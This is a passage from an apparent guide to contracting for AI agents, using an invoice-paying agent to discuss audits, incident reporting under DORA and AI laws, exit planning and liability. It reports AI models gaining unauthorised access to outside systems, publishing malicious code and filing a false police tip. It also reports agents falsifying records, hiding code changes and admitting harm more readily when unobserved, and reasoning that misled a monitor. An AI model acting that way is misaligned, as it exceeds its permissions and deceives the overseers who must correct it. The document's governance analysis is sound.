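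On 5 November METR published two further documents based on much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR was allowed to say so and to list in general terms what it could not discuss.

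A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full report. On 4 December, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December.

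Users of a SOC 2 report can rely on it to some extent without seeing all the auditor's working papers, because the auditor follows published criteria, belongs to a regulated profession and risks penalties for careless work. Assessors of AI developers have little of this support. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and developers do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If so, readers of AI assessments need to see more of the underlying evidence than readers of an accountant's report do, but they currently see less.

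Independence is another concern. Gyges (2026) flatly answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. These ties did not stop METR from publicly criticising Anthropic in its October and November reports, which came out after Gyges wrote. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has, is harder to answer. Under DORA, a bank's right to inspect its supplier rests on law and a signed contract, whereas AI developers mostly choose whom to admit. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

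These assessments also address different questions from those of a company with an invoice agent. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation, and Apollo will look for attempts by models to subvert human control. Neither is likely to discover that a model misreads tables on the second page of an invoice. The company can use the published findings to decide how much monitoring a model needs, but it has to test the agent's accuracy on its own invoices. Its contract with the provider should therefore guarantee a test copy of the version that handles live payments.

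## Incident reporting

An audit may happen once a year or never. The rest of the time, the customer depends on the provider to tell it when something goes wrong, and the provider may depend on companies further down the supply chain to tell it.

### The chain of notice

Suppose a bank hires a provider to pay its invoices with an AI agent, and an update to the underlying model makes the agent misread some amounts. The model's developer has to report the fault to the provider, the provider has to report it to the bank, and sometimes the bank has to report it to its regulator. A different contract or law governs each report, and the time limit usually starts when the company that has to make the report becomes aware of the problem.

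For EU financial firms, DORA sets the deadlines for reporting major incidents to regulators. A firm must send an initial notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A more detailed intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification. The final report, which includes the root cause, is due within a month of the intermediate report or its latest update.

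The 24-hour limit discourages firms from delaying classification. If the bank learns of the fault at 9 a.m. on Wednesday and classifies it as major at 11 a.m., it has until 3 p.m. to notify the regulator. If it waits until 8 a.m. on Thursday to classify the fault, it has one hour to send the notification.

The earlier steps can together take longer than the last one. If both contracts in the example also allow 24 hours, a developer that discovers the fault on Monday morning can tell the provider on Tuesday, the provider can tell the bank on Wednesday, and the bank can tell the regulator on Thursday. Everyone has met their deadline, but an agent with a limit of $500,000 a day could have paid out $1.5 million by then. The bank can save a day by requiring the provider to forward the developer's warnings at once, before working out whether they affect the bank.

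A bigger weakness is that these clocks start only when somebody notices the fault, so a fault that goes unnoticed for six months breaches no deadline. The contract can start the clock earlier, when the provider knew or should have known of the fault. For an agent, it can be more exact and use the time of the first alert or log entry that recorded the event. Without such a term, the parties may argue over whether information that only the agent had counts as the provider's knowledge.

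### What EU financial firms reported in 2025

The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (European Supervisory Authorities, June 2026) is the first annual review of these reports by the EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities. It counts 3,383 major incidents, or 0.18 per firm subject to DORA. Banks reported more than 60% of them and payment companies another 16%. Failures at third parties, which include technology providers and other financial firms, caused 29%.

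There were fewer separate failures than reports. When one provider's system fails, every client for which the incident is major has to report it, so a single fault can generate dozens of reports. The provider may file one combined report for all of them. That would be sensible for a company whose agents work for many banks, because the company knows sooner than any client how far a fault has spread.

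According to the review's summary, two thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption to clients and transactions. The detailed figures are slightly lower, with almost 60% of incidents affecting fewer than 1,000 clients or none, and 58% affecting fewer than 1,000 transactions or none. The authorities suggest that firms detected problems early and contained them.

The figures also leave out about 15% of the incidents that firms notified, because no final report had arrived by 5 February 2026, so firms probably notified close to 4,000. Some of the missing cases may have turned out not to be major, but others were presumably still open because they were hard to resolve, and including those could make the results look worse. The cost figures are even less reliable. Firms reported no cost for almost 40% of incidents, although they are meant to count staff time, and some entered dates where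 the form asked for amounts of money.

The authorities warn against treating a high number of reported incidents as a sign of weakness. Banks and payment companies have had more practice at reporting because a 2018 law already required them to report similar incidents. The law firm Pillsbury concludes that a high count may reflect how well a firm detects and reports incidents. Likewise, if one provider of AI agents reported 12 incidents last year and another reported none, a customer choosing between them should ask both how they detect incidents.

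### Whether a wrong payment counts

DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises "the security of the network and information systems" and harms the firm's data or services. Suppose the bank's agent misreads a table and sends $50,000 to the wrong firm. The error was unplanned and harmed a service. But no intruder broke in, the system stayed available, and the agent used only permissions it was supposed to have. On a narrow reading, the system's security was not compromised, so there was no incident.

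In practice firms read the definition more broadly. In 2025, 51% of major incidents were system failures and only 10% were cybersecurity incidents, so an ordinary malfunction can evidently count. The bank would then have to decide whether its agent malfunctioned or made a mistake, as a clerk might. The reporting form lists five root causes: malicious action, process failure, system failure or malfunction, human error, and external events. None clearly describes an agent that ran normally and made a bad decision. The published figures do not show how many incidents involved AI agents.

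DORA also covers payment-related incidents at banks and payment companies, whether or not a computer caused them. If an agent misdirected clients' payments, the incident would probably fall into this category. It is less clear whether it would if the agent misdirected payments for the bank's own bills. Payment-related incidents made up 18% of the 2025 total, and the European Supervisory Authorities suspect that firms underreported them.

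The incident must also be major. Most of those in 2025 qualified because of their duration and downtime, or because of the number of clients, counterparties and transactions affected. A steady trickle of wrong payments causes no downtime, and each firm applies the thresholds only to its own losses. A faulty model could therefore cause ten wrong payments at each of 300 banks, 3,000 in total, without any bank having a major incident. The Mills Review raised concerns about this kind of harm across many firms.

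A company outside finance has no DORA to rely on, so it has to define an incident in its contract. For the invoice agent, the provider might have to give notice within 24 hours of:

- any payment outside the agent's delegation of authority, whatever the amount;
- any attempt at such a payment, even if the payment system blocked it;
- five or more wrong payments that seem to have the same cause;
- any gap or unexplained change in the decision log;
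- any warning from the model developer about a fault that could affect the agent.

Blocked attempts belong on the list because they show what the agent would do if the block failed.

### Laws on AI incidents

Newer laws require companies to report certain AI incidents to governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely but sets a shorter reporting deadline. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for developers and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

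The EU's AI Act places one set of duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks and another on companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights or the developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
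| RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Without undue delay |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers of the systems | The same | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |

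The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code gives developers two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm. The Act originally scheduled the duties for high-risk systems for August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most uses.

The AI Act also requires companies that use a high-risk system to monitor it, keep logs, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Reed and colleagues consider the duty to suspend absolute, whereas most of the other duties require only reasonable care. They also criticise the Act for encouraging box-ticking, because a regulator can check that a company filed its reports without judging whether the reports made anything safer.

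These laws would do little to help the company that uses the invoice agent. They require reports only of incidents far more serious than a misdirected payment, and the reports go to governments. California will publish only anonymised summaries. The company could ask its provider to pass on any incident notice from the model developer, but a small provider may have no right to receive one.

### Anthropic's incidents as a test of detection

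Even a company that builds AI models can take months to notice what its models have done. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. Anthropic then began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July.

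The earliest of the three cases happened in April. In one case, the models reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. In August, staff found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

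Anthropic had bought the tests from a supplier called Irregular. The two companies misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither knew that the connection was live. Anthropic discovered the problem and told Irregular, although in an outsourcing chain the provider is supposed to warn the customer.

Anthropic took three days to pass on what it had found, longer than DORA allows a bank to notify its regulator of a major incident. But the oldest of the first three cases had gone undetected for about three months, and the fourth for about seven. A stricter deadline for giving notice would have affected only the three-day delay.

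Anthropic's first explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that they had acted recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. This is a good argument for DORA's series of reports, because the first can state what happened and who is affected, and leave the cause for later.

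In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases from tests and internal use. In one, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police found it in their records only after Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission.

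Other cases involved websites of federal, state and local agencies, as Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

News reports of the Philadelphia case don't show how much of the 81-day delay in telling the police came before Anthropic noticed the tip. Anthropic would have met even a 24-hour deadline if it found the tip on 6 October, but if it found the tip in August, it waited weeks to tell the police. A customer should therefore require the provider to state in every incident report when the event happened, when the provider detected it and when the provider gave notice. These times show whether a delay came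 from slow detection, which calls for better monitoring, or from somebody knowing about the event and not reporting it promptly.

SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report the cybersecurity incidents, since nobody appears to have been hurt and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to evade oversight. The public may have learned of the incidents mainly because OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for them, and Anthropic then chose to publish what it found.

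### Who notices when no employee does the work

When clerks pay the invoices, the clerk who made a mistake or a colleague may spot it and tell a supervisor or, if the supervisor isn't interested, the customer. An agent has no such colleagues. That leaves the provider's engineers, the staff who handle referred invoices, affected outsiders, monitoring software and the agent itself to detect and report mistakes.

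Outsiders notice and report some mistakes much more reliably than others. A seller who hasn't been paid will usually complain, but one who has been paid twice may say nothing, and a fraudster won't report being paid. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not noticed that something had entered their systems, although they had a strong interest in noticing. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own records. The company can improve its chances of hearing about mistakes by giving suppliers an address for payment problems that reaches its own staff as well as the provider.

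Software has to do most of the rest, and what it examines matters. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the safeguards in one of its products, which block dangerous actions, would have stopped two of the incidents. Monitors designed to examine a model's reasoning after the event missed the most serious case because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. A monitor for the invoice agent should therefore compare payments with bank records and the supplier file, and should not clear a payment just because the agent gave a good reason for it.

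Staff also have to read the alerts, many of which may be false. Suppose 1% of the 20,000 monthly invoices go wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the correct ones. It would raise 180 true alarms and 396 false ones a month. With nearly 30 alerts each working day, fewer than a third of them real, staff might begin to dismiss them without much thought. The parties could send alerts about large payments or new bank details to a named person immediately and collect the rest in a daily list.

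### Whether agents report their own errors

An agent that misreads an amount usually can't report the error at the time because it has no sign of it. A sign may come later, for example when a bank rejects a payment or a supplier's statement doesn't match. It then matters whether the agent alerts a person, corrects the error quietly or carries on.

In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model eventually recognised that its target was real and stopped. This may have been luck, because when researchers restarted the model from earlier points, it usually went on with the attack. Anthropic learned of the case only from its July review, so stopping did not by itself alert anyone. In the January incident, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. An agent needs a way to halt its work and reach a person. The invoice agent's reports should go to the company and the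 provider at the same time.

When researchers questioned the models afterwards, the one that had stopped acknowledged its biased reasoning. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package, was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. That is a bad sign for incident reporting, which exists to inform outsiders.

None of the four incidents involved an attempt to hide what had happened, but agents have made such attempts in other tests. Anthropic has published case studies in which agents altered records or hid changes to code. In the study by Li and colleagues, one model falsified patient results and described the changes as corrections of data errors. An agent that believes or claims that its changes are corrections has no reason to report them as errors.

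Most of this evidence comes from extreme situations, and the cybersecurity tests ran without the usual safeguards, so it gives little idea of how often an agent doing routine office work would report a mistake. The company can measure that itself. Suppose staff check a random sample of the month's invoices and find 30 wrong payments, 12 of which the agent had already reported. That suggests the agent reports about 40% of its errors, so if it reported 40 across the whole month, it probably made around 100. The estimate is rough because the sample contains so few errors, but it is much better than treating the agent's 40 reports as a complete count. The company should repeat the exercise after every model update.

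### Monitoring as evidence against the firm

Reed and colleagues argue that regulation can give firms a reason to avoid monitoring their agents well. A firm that monitors very little can plausibly say it did not know about a problem. Close monitoring removes that excuse, and once the firm knows, it may have a duty to intervene. The information may also come too late to prevent the harm but still show that the firm was responsible. In those circumstances, they think, firms will naturally prefer not to know.

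The problem grows when several regulators are involved. If a British bank's monitoring for the FCA reveals that its AI is biased against some applicants, the same evidence might show breaches of data protection law and the EU AI Act. Each regulator would then have a document proving that the bank knew about the bias, whereas without the monitoring it would have had to argue that the bank should have known.

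Anthropic's experience partly fits the argument. It searched its records thoroughly, published what it found, and received bad publicity and criticism from the Philadelphia police. A developer that had never searched would have avoided this, at least for a while. But not searching is risky, because an agent's actions leave traces in other people's systems, and a firm whose victims discover the problem first has to explain both the harm and its failure to notice.

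One reply is to make the alerts automatic. In August Anthropic described a real-time system that detects a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. If a similar system for the invoice agent sends every alert to both companies, no manager at the provider can withhold one. Because the alert also makes the customer aware, one sent at 2 a.m. on a Saturday could start a bank's 24-hour reporting period under DORA, so the bank needs someone on duty to read it. Automation doesn't fully answer the objection, since a firm that prefers not to know can decline to install the system or set it to detect very little.

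A disclosure duty like the one in the FCA's outsourcing rules is not enough by itself, because a provider can comply with it while knowing very little. A duty to monitor addresses this more directly, because a provider that fails to look for problems is then in breach. The AI Act's logging and monitoring duties work this way for high-risk systems. A contract can do the same for the invoice agent by listing the checks the provider must run and letting the customer test them. For example, the customer could submit ten invoices it knows are faulty, with payments blocked, and count the alerts.

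Regulators can also treat firms more leniently when they report their own failures. Reed and colleagues quote the UK data protection regulator's enforcement policy, under which firms that report themselves and cooperate can expect the regulator to take this into account. The promise is vague and doesn't bind other regulators who might use the same evidence. Firms may be more reassured by the European authorities' statement that incident counts are not a sign of weakness, and by DORA's requirement that the annual review be anonymised and aggregated.

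A provider that considers only the money will report a fault if the contract's penalty for staying silent exceeds the cost of reporting divided by the chance that the customer will find out anyway. Suppose a provider that reports a fault pays the usual $800 service credit, and the customer's own checks would reveal one unreported fault in four. The penalty then has to exceed $3,200. If the customer checks more invoices and raises that chance to one in two, a penalty just above $1,600 is enough.

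The customer could also waive the credit for faults that the provider reports within a day. It should keep its right to compensation for the misdirected money, because without it the provider would have little reason to prevent the fault. The penalty for not reporting a fault should apply only if the provider knew of the fault or had failed to run the agreed checks. Otherwise it would punish honest providers for errors that those checks could not have caught.

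## Ending the arrangement and removing the agent

A customer that keeps finding faults its provider did not report will eventually want to leave. The exit terms determine how quickly it can leave and whether its invoices still get paid in the meantime. These terms matter even to a customer with no plans to leave, because a provider has less reason to improve if it knows the customer is stuck.

### Exit terms, from termination to step-in

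Outsourcing customers can usually terminate on many more grounds than providers can. *Technology and Outsourcing 2025* (Harvey, Parks and colleagues, 2025) lists ten that are typical for customers in the United States. Several concern the provider's work: a material breach, persistent breaches, a data security breach, a failed transition, or service levels missed badly enough. Others are the provider's insolvency, a change in its ownership, a change in regulation, and a long interruption that neither side caused. The customer can also terminate "for convenience", without giving a reason. The provider can generally terminate only if the customer fails to pay a material amount.

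These terms protect a customer that has closed its accounts department and could not reopen it in a month. A company that buys an AI agent by subscription may have much less protection. Walter (2026), in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question*, warns that the vendor may raise prices, limit usage, replace the model or shut the product down, and that the contract may give the customer little defence.

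After the customer gives notice, an outsourcing provider normally keeps working while the customer arranges a replacement. DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include such a transition period. Some contracts also include a promise not to withhold the service, and a court can enforce it by ordering the provider to continue. The company with the invoice agent would need a transition period because it receives about 1,000 invoices each working day. At five minutes an invoice, handling them by hand would take 83 hours a day, which is work for more than ten people.

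During the transition the provider passes on what it knows, such as written procedures, system settings, open disputes and the names of suppliers that need special treatment. It also returns the customer's data in a usable format, and the returned files should include the decision log. The provider should delete its copies, and get its subcontractors to delete theirs, only after the customer has checked that the files are complete. The customer then cancels the provider's access to the customer's systems.

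Step-in rights let the customer, or another company it chooses, temporarily take over a failing service that cannot wait for a replacement, while the contract continues. The contract has to state what triggers the right (for example, five days without payments), who bears the cost, and when the provider gets the service back. Harvey and colleagues note that exit protections can include rights to the provider's equipment, software, staff and facilities, which the customer would also need to step in.

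When a provider's clerks do the work, the customer could send a manager to the provider's office to direct them. To take over an agent, the manager needs control of its instructions, its tools, the computers it runs on and the provider's account with the model developer. The developer may not allow another company to use that account. If the provider has run out of money, the developer and the hosting company may already have cut off its service, leaving nothing to take over. The customer can prepare by keeping a current copy of the instructions and tool code, opening its own account with the developer, and training someone to run the agent. These preparations cost money and require some of the expertise the customer hired the provider to supply.

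### How hard suppliers are to replace

The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82% of banks' critical outsourcing to external providers was difficult or impossible to replace at the end of 2023, up from 80% a year earlier. Of that 82%, 95% was also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house.

Law firms such as Arthur Cox describe the 82% as a share of outsourcing arrangements, but the ECB weights it by budget, so one large contract can count for more than many small ones. The ECB's *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025), the slides the newsletter draws on, also separates "difficult" from "impossible".

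| Moving the service to another provider | Share of budget, end of 2022 | Share of budget, end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20.3% | 17.7% |
| Difficult | 67.2% | 73.7% |
| Impossible | 12.5% | 8.6% |

The headline figure rose because the "difficult" category grew, while the "impossible" category shrank by almost a third. Banks rated about a third of the impossible-to-replace contracts, by value, as impossible to bring in-house too, so they see no way to exit contracts worth about 3% of the budget.

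At the end of 2022, according to the ECB, banks considered 529 of 10,427 critical external contracts (5%) impossible to replace. These contracts took 12.5% of the budget, so they cost about two and a half times as much as the average contract. Banks depend most heavily on their largest suppliers.

These ratings are the banks' own opinions, and most are probably not based on an attempt to leave. "Difficult" could also mean anything from a busy quarter to a three-year project.

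No later edition with comparable figures has appeared. The ECB's annual report on its supervision in 2025 says that DORA's register of technology suppliers has replaced the old reporting. The report says the first data from the register confirmed that suppliers are hard to replace and services are hard to bring back in-house, but it gives no percentage.

AI agents could make some of this easier, because a new agent needs no recruitment or office. But a company may have fewer alternatives than it appears to. Under DORA (European Union, 2022), the factors for judging whether a technology supplier is replaceable include the number of suppliers in the market, their market shares and the complexity of the technology. There might be dozens of providers of invoice agents, most of them building on the same few developers' models. Changing provider would then not get rid of a fault in the model.

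### Access, scheduled tasks and other agents

The company can cancel an agent's access at any time, without giving it notice or finding it other work, and without worrying that it will neglect its duties in the last few weeks. A provider that withdraws 20 clerks has to redeploy them or make them redundant, and the customer has to collect their passes.

Finding all of the agent's access takes more care. A clerk may have one login, but the invoice agent could have separate credentials for the payment system, the supplier file, the delivery records and the mailbox that receives invoices. The provider's engineers may also have accounts for maintaining it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, study software that checks an agent's requests before they reach outside services, and point out that an agent with its own credentials for those services can bypass the checks.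 The company should therefore cancel every credential in its own systems, rather than ask the provider to delete its copies, and then test each one to confirm that it no longer works.

It is best to start by cancelling the permission to make payments. The agent, or the provider's engineers, may still need to read records for a few days to finish the handover.

Scheduled tasks can outlast the agent that created them. The agent may have set up a payment run for every Friday, or told the bank to pay a landlord on the first of each month. The bank will keep paying the landlord until someone cancels the order. A task on the provider's computers might even start the agent again. The company should ask for a list of scheduled tasks and compare it with the orders its bank has on file.

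Some agents also start other agents. The invoice agent might create one to chase missing delivery records and another to answer suppliers' emails, each with its own credentials. These agents may keep running after the invoice agent is switched off, whereas colleagues helping a clerk would hear that the clerk had left and stop or ask what to do. The provider should keep a register of every agent that the invoice agent starts, with its permissions, and give each one credentials that expire within a day unless somebody renews them. After the removal, the company should watch for logins with any of these credentials until at least the end of the next quarter, because some tasks run only then.

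### Payments in progress

On the last day, some payments will be unfinished. The new provider's agent can safely start on invoices the old agent never touched and leave alone those the bank has confirmed. Payments the old agent sent without getting a reply are dangerous. The bank may have done nothing, or it may have paid and the confirmation got lost. If the new agent sees no confirmation and pays through a different bank, the seller may receive the money twice.

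Waghmare and Sufi ran 2,400 simulated episodes to compare four policies for handling such faults. They ran 50 variations of each of 12 kinds of episode, most of them faults, under each policy. They used scripts to make the requests and simple programs to simulate the suppliers, and did not test any AI model. A separate ledger recorded what the suppliers actually did, regardless of what they reported.

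One policy was to try the next supplier after any error. In all 150 episodes where the first supplier had acted but its reply was lost or unusable, this policy duplicated the action. The researchers' own program, the Open Process Control Plane, moved to another supplier only after a clear refusal. If the outcome was uncertain, it stopped and recorded which supplier to ask. It never caused a duplicate at a second supplier.

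In another group of 50 episodes, the first supplier timed out before doing anything, so it was safe to try a second. Doing so completed the task every time, but the cautious program completed none of the tasks straight away because it could not tell this kind of timeout from one that followed a completed action. The company's new provider could not tell them apart either.

The results do not show how often duplicates occur in practice, since the researchers caused every fault deliberately and the 50 variations were not 50 different faults. A company does not need this particular program, because a second one that the researchers assembled from the same basic checks gave the same results.

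A smaller experiment more closely resembles a change of provider. The researchers stopped the program partway through a task and restarted it with the order of the suppliers reversed. The program eventually reported success in all 60 runs, but in 25 of them the action happened twice. In 20 of those, the program had kept its records only in temporary memory and lost them in the restart. In the other five, it had saved its records and returned to the original supplier, but that supplier did not recognise the repeated request and acted again.

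The old provider should hand over a list of every payment that has received no reply, and the new agent should take no action on those payments until the bank's records show what happened. A departing clerk could simply tell a successor which payments to check with the bank, but an agent's successor has to rely on the list.

The bank may not catch the duplicate either. Waghmare and Sufi's program identified repeated requests by their reference, so it treated the same request under a new reference as new. Two providers will probably number their payments differently. The company can avoid this by requiring both providers to build each payment's reference from the supplier's identity and the invoice number.

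### What the agent stored

Many agents keep notes between tasks. The invoice agent might record that one supplier sends credit notes late and that another splits its deliveries. A provider's clerks remember such details and take that knowledge with them when they leave. The agent's notes are files, so the company can read them, copy them for the next provider and then have the old provider delete them.

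The provider may object that the notes contain its own know-how or information about other clients. From the start, the contract should give the customer ownership of any notes about its own suppliers and require the provider to store them separately. Walter suggests that customers should also be able to export the system's configuration. Even with all the instructions and notes, a new agent may behave differently, because instructions that suit one model may need rewriting for another.

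Practices that nobody wrote down are a harder problem. For example, the agent may have held one builder's invoices until the 10th of the month for two years, with no reason given in its instructions or notes. The builder's delivery records may arrive late, a site manager may once have asked for the delay, or the agent may have misread a rule. If clerks had done the work, one of them could probably have explained the delay, which is partly why some exit terms give the customer access to the provider's staff. That access may not help with an agent, because the provider's engineers know how it works but may never have heard of the builder.

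The company can use the decision log to compare a year of decisions with the written rules and list those that departed from them. If one invoice in 200 was handled differently from the rules, there will be 1,200 cases to read, which would take about 100 hours. The company can also try variations of the builder's invoices on a test copy of the old agent. This may reveal what triggers the delay, though not whether the delay is a good idea. The company can run such tests for as long as the underlying model is available, whereas a former clerk would be unlikely to come back to help.

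### Customer data used in training

Deleting files does not remove what a model has learned from them. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights, using examples from many sources. No part of the model corresponds to one customer's invoices, so the provider cannot directly delete what the model learned from them. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without those invoices, which may cost far more than the contract was worth.

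Removing what a model learned from a customer's data is much easier if the provider trained a separate add-on for each customer and left the shared model unchanged, because the provider can then delete the add-on. A company that agrees to let the provider train on its data should ask for this arrangement and for a record of which data went into which model.

People cannot unlearn a client's prices either. If a clerk who knows what the company pays for steel joins a competitor, the company has to rely on a duty of confidentiality. But a clerk works in one place at a time and forgets details, whereas a shared model may serve hundreds of companies at once, including competitors. The model might never repeat the prices to them, and might be unable to, but neither the provider nor the company can easily prove that it won't.

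Waghmare and Sufi's software passes a supplier only the fields it needs for each task, but they acknowledge that it cannot take back data the supplier has already received. Before sharing any data, the company therefore has to decide whether the provider may train on it, rather than leaving that decision to the exit clause.

### When the developer retires the model

Sometimes the developer retires the model before the customer ends the arrangement. Developers retire models regularly, regardless of which version a customer's contract names. Anthropic says it does so because the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with their number. The company has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, but this does not guarantee that customers can keep using the model.

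Providers differ in how much notice they give before retiring a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. This gives Anthropic's customers less protection than an older version of the page, which promised at least six months, with a footnote, and named a date, at least a year after a model's launch, until which the model would remain available.

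The terms also depend on where the provider gets the model. According to an undated copy of Microsoft's terms for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, Microsoft offers a generally available version for at least 12 months, and existing customers may keep it for six more. The hosting company DigitalOcean emails customers 14 days before a model is retired, though it may adjust this notice period to fit OpenAI's and Anthropic's schedules. Anthropic tells customers who use its models through a cloud platform to check which dates apply to them instead of relying on an email.

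Even a published notice period can lead to arguments. On 30 October 2026 a developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the company would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January without the required notice. One complaint does not prove that OpenAI broke its policy, but a provider that relies on these models may not have time to settle the question.

An agent stops working after its model's retirement date, even for customers who use the model through another company's software. Make, which sells software for automating office tasks, warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Customers had to find the affected steps and choose another model themselves.

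Sixty days is a short time for the invoice agent. If the provider takes two weeks to tell the company, and the company wants to run the new model alongside the old one for a full month, only 16 days remain to rewrite instructions and fix any problems the trial reveals. With 14 days' notice, a company that reviews its provider monthly could learn of the retirement only after it happened. The nearest human equivalent would be a provider losing its entire staff on one day, whereas clerks leave one or two at a time and those who stay teach the newcomers.

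Walter's questions for an AI contract cover most of what the company needs: how much notice it gets, whether it can keep the existing version for a transition period, and whether it can terminate if the change substantially affects its business. A small provider cannot promise to keep a model the developer has withdrawn, but it can promise to forward the developer's notice within a day, to have a second model tested and ready, and to let the company leave without a fee if the replacement misses the accuracy target. Because OpenAI reserves the right to act faster for safety reasons, the company also needs a plan for getting no notice, such as a list of the suppliers its own staff would pay first.

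### Rehearsing the exit

Arthur Cox advises firms to test their exit plans regularly, and regulators are paying more attention to exit planning. *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms* (Hodge, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the EU's main banking regulator issued guidelines for large banks on managing outages at important IT providers and the loss of a third party that supplies critical services.

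Removing an agent is easier to rehearse than removing a team of 20 clerks, who would be hard to send home for a day as a test. The company can switch the agent off for a day, have staff pay the urgent invoices by hand, and send copies of the rest to a second provider's agent that has no access to real money.

A rehearsal can still be misleading. Waghmare and Sufi generated 160 records of hypothetical supplier changes and ran them through their program's own check, which accepts a change only if the replacement gives the expected result in every test case. The check accepted four, but one of those had no test cases, so it passed without the replacement being tested. The company should ask to see the test invoices as well as the score.

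How long a trial takes is also a poor guide to how long a real exit would take. Waghmare and Sufi recommend separately recording the time spent on contracts, on bringing in the new supplier and on the technical switch. The second provider's agent might process the test invoices within an hour, but negotiating the contract could take ten weeks and connecting the agent to the payment system another four. If the old provider has to stay for only 60 days after notice, the company would be without a service for more than five weeks. The company should ask for a longer transition period while the provider still wants its business.

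## Liability when the agent is not a legal person

Every promise in an outsourcing contract depends on the customer being able to claim against a legal person if the promise is broken. A legal person is a human or organisation that can legally own assets, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI agent is not a legal person. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), every jurisdiction that has ruled on the question classes AI systems as objects, not as holders of rights and duties.

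### What a legal person brings to a contract

A court can enforce a provider's contract and can take the provider's money or property if it breaks that contract. The provider also needs its reputation, and in some industries a licence, to win other work. Individual officers have something to lose too. For example, a regulator fined TSB's chief information officer personally.

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes an article by Shruti Rajagopalan on two thousand years of non-human legal persons, including Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments, companies and rivers. These legal persons all acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent, by contrast, acts itself but has no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for it.

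Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes that an agent cannot pay fines or damages or appear in court. Kolt adds that punishing an agent would probably not change its behaviour, because agents do not by default value money, freedom or reputation. Penalties are also a poor fit because they deter people who could do the work properly but are tempted not to, whereas an agent that misreads an invoice usually lacks competence rather than motivation.

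The law therefore has to connect the agent's actions to a person or company, and legal scholars disagree about how.

### The agent as an instrument

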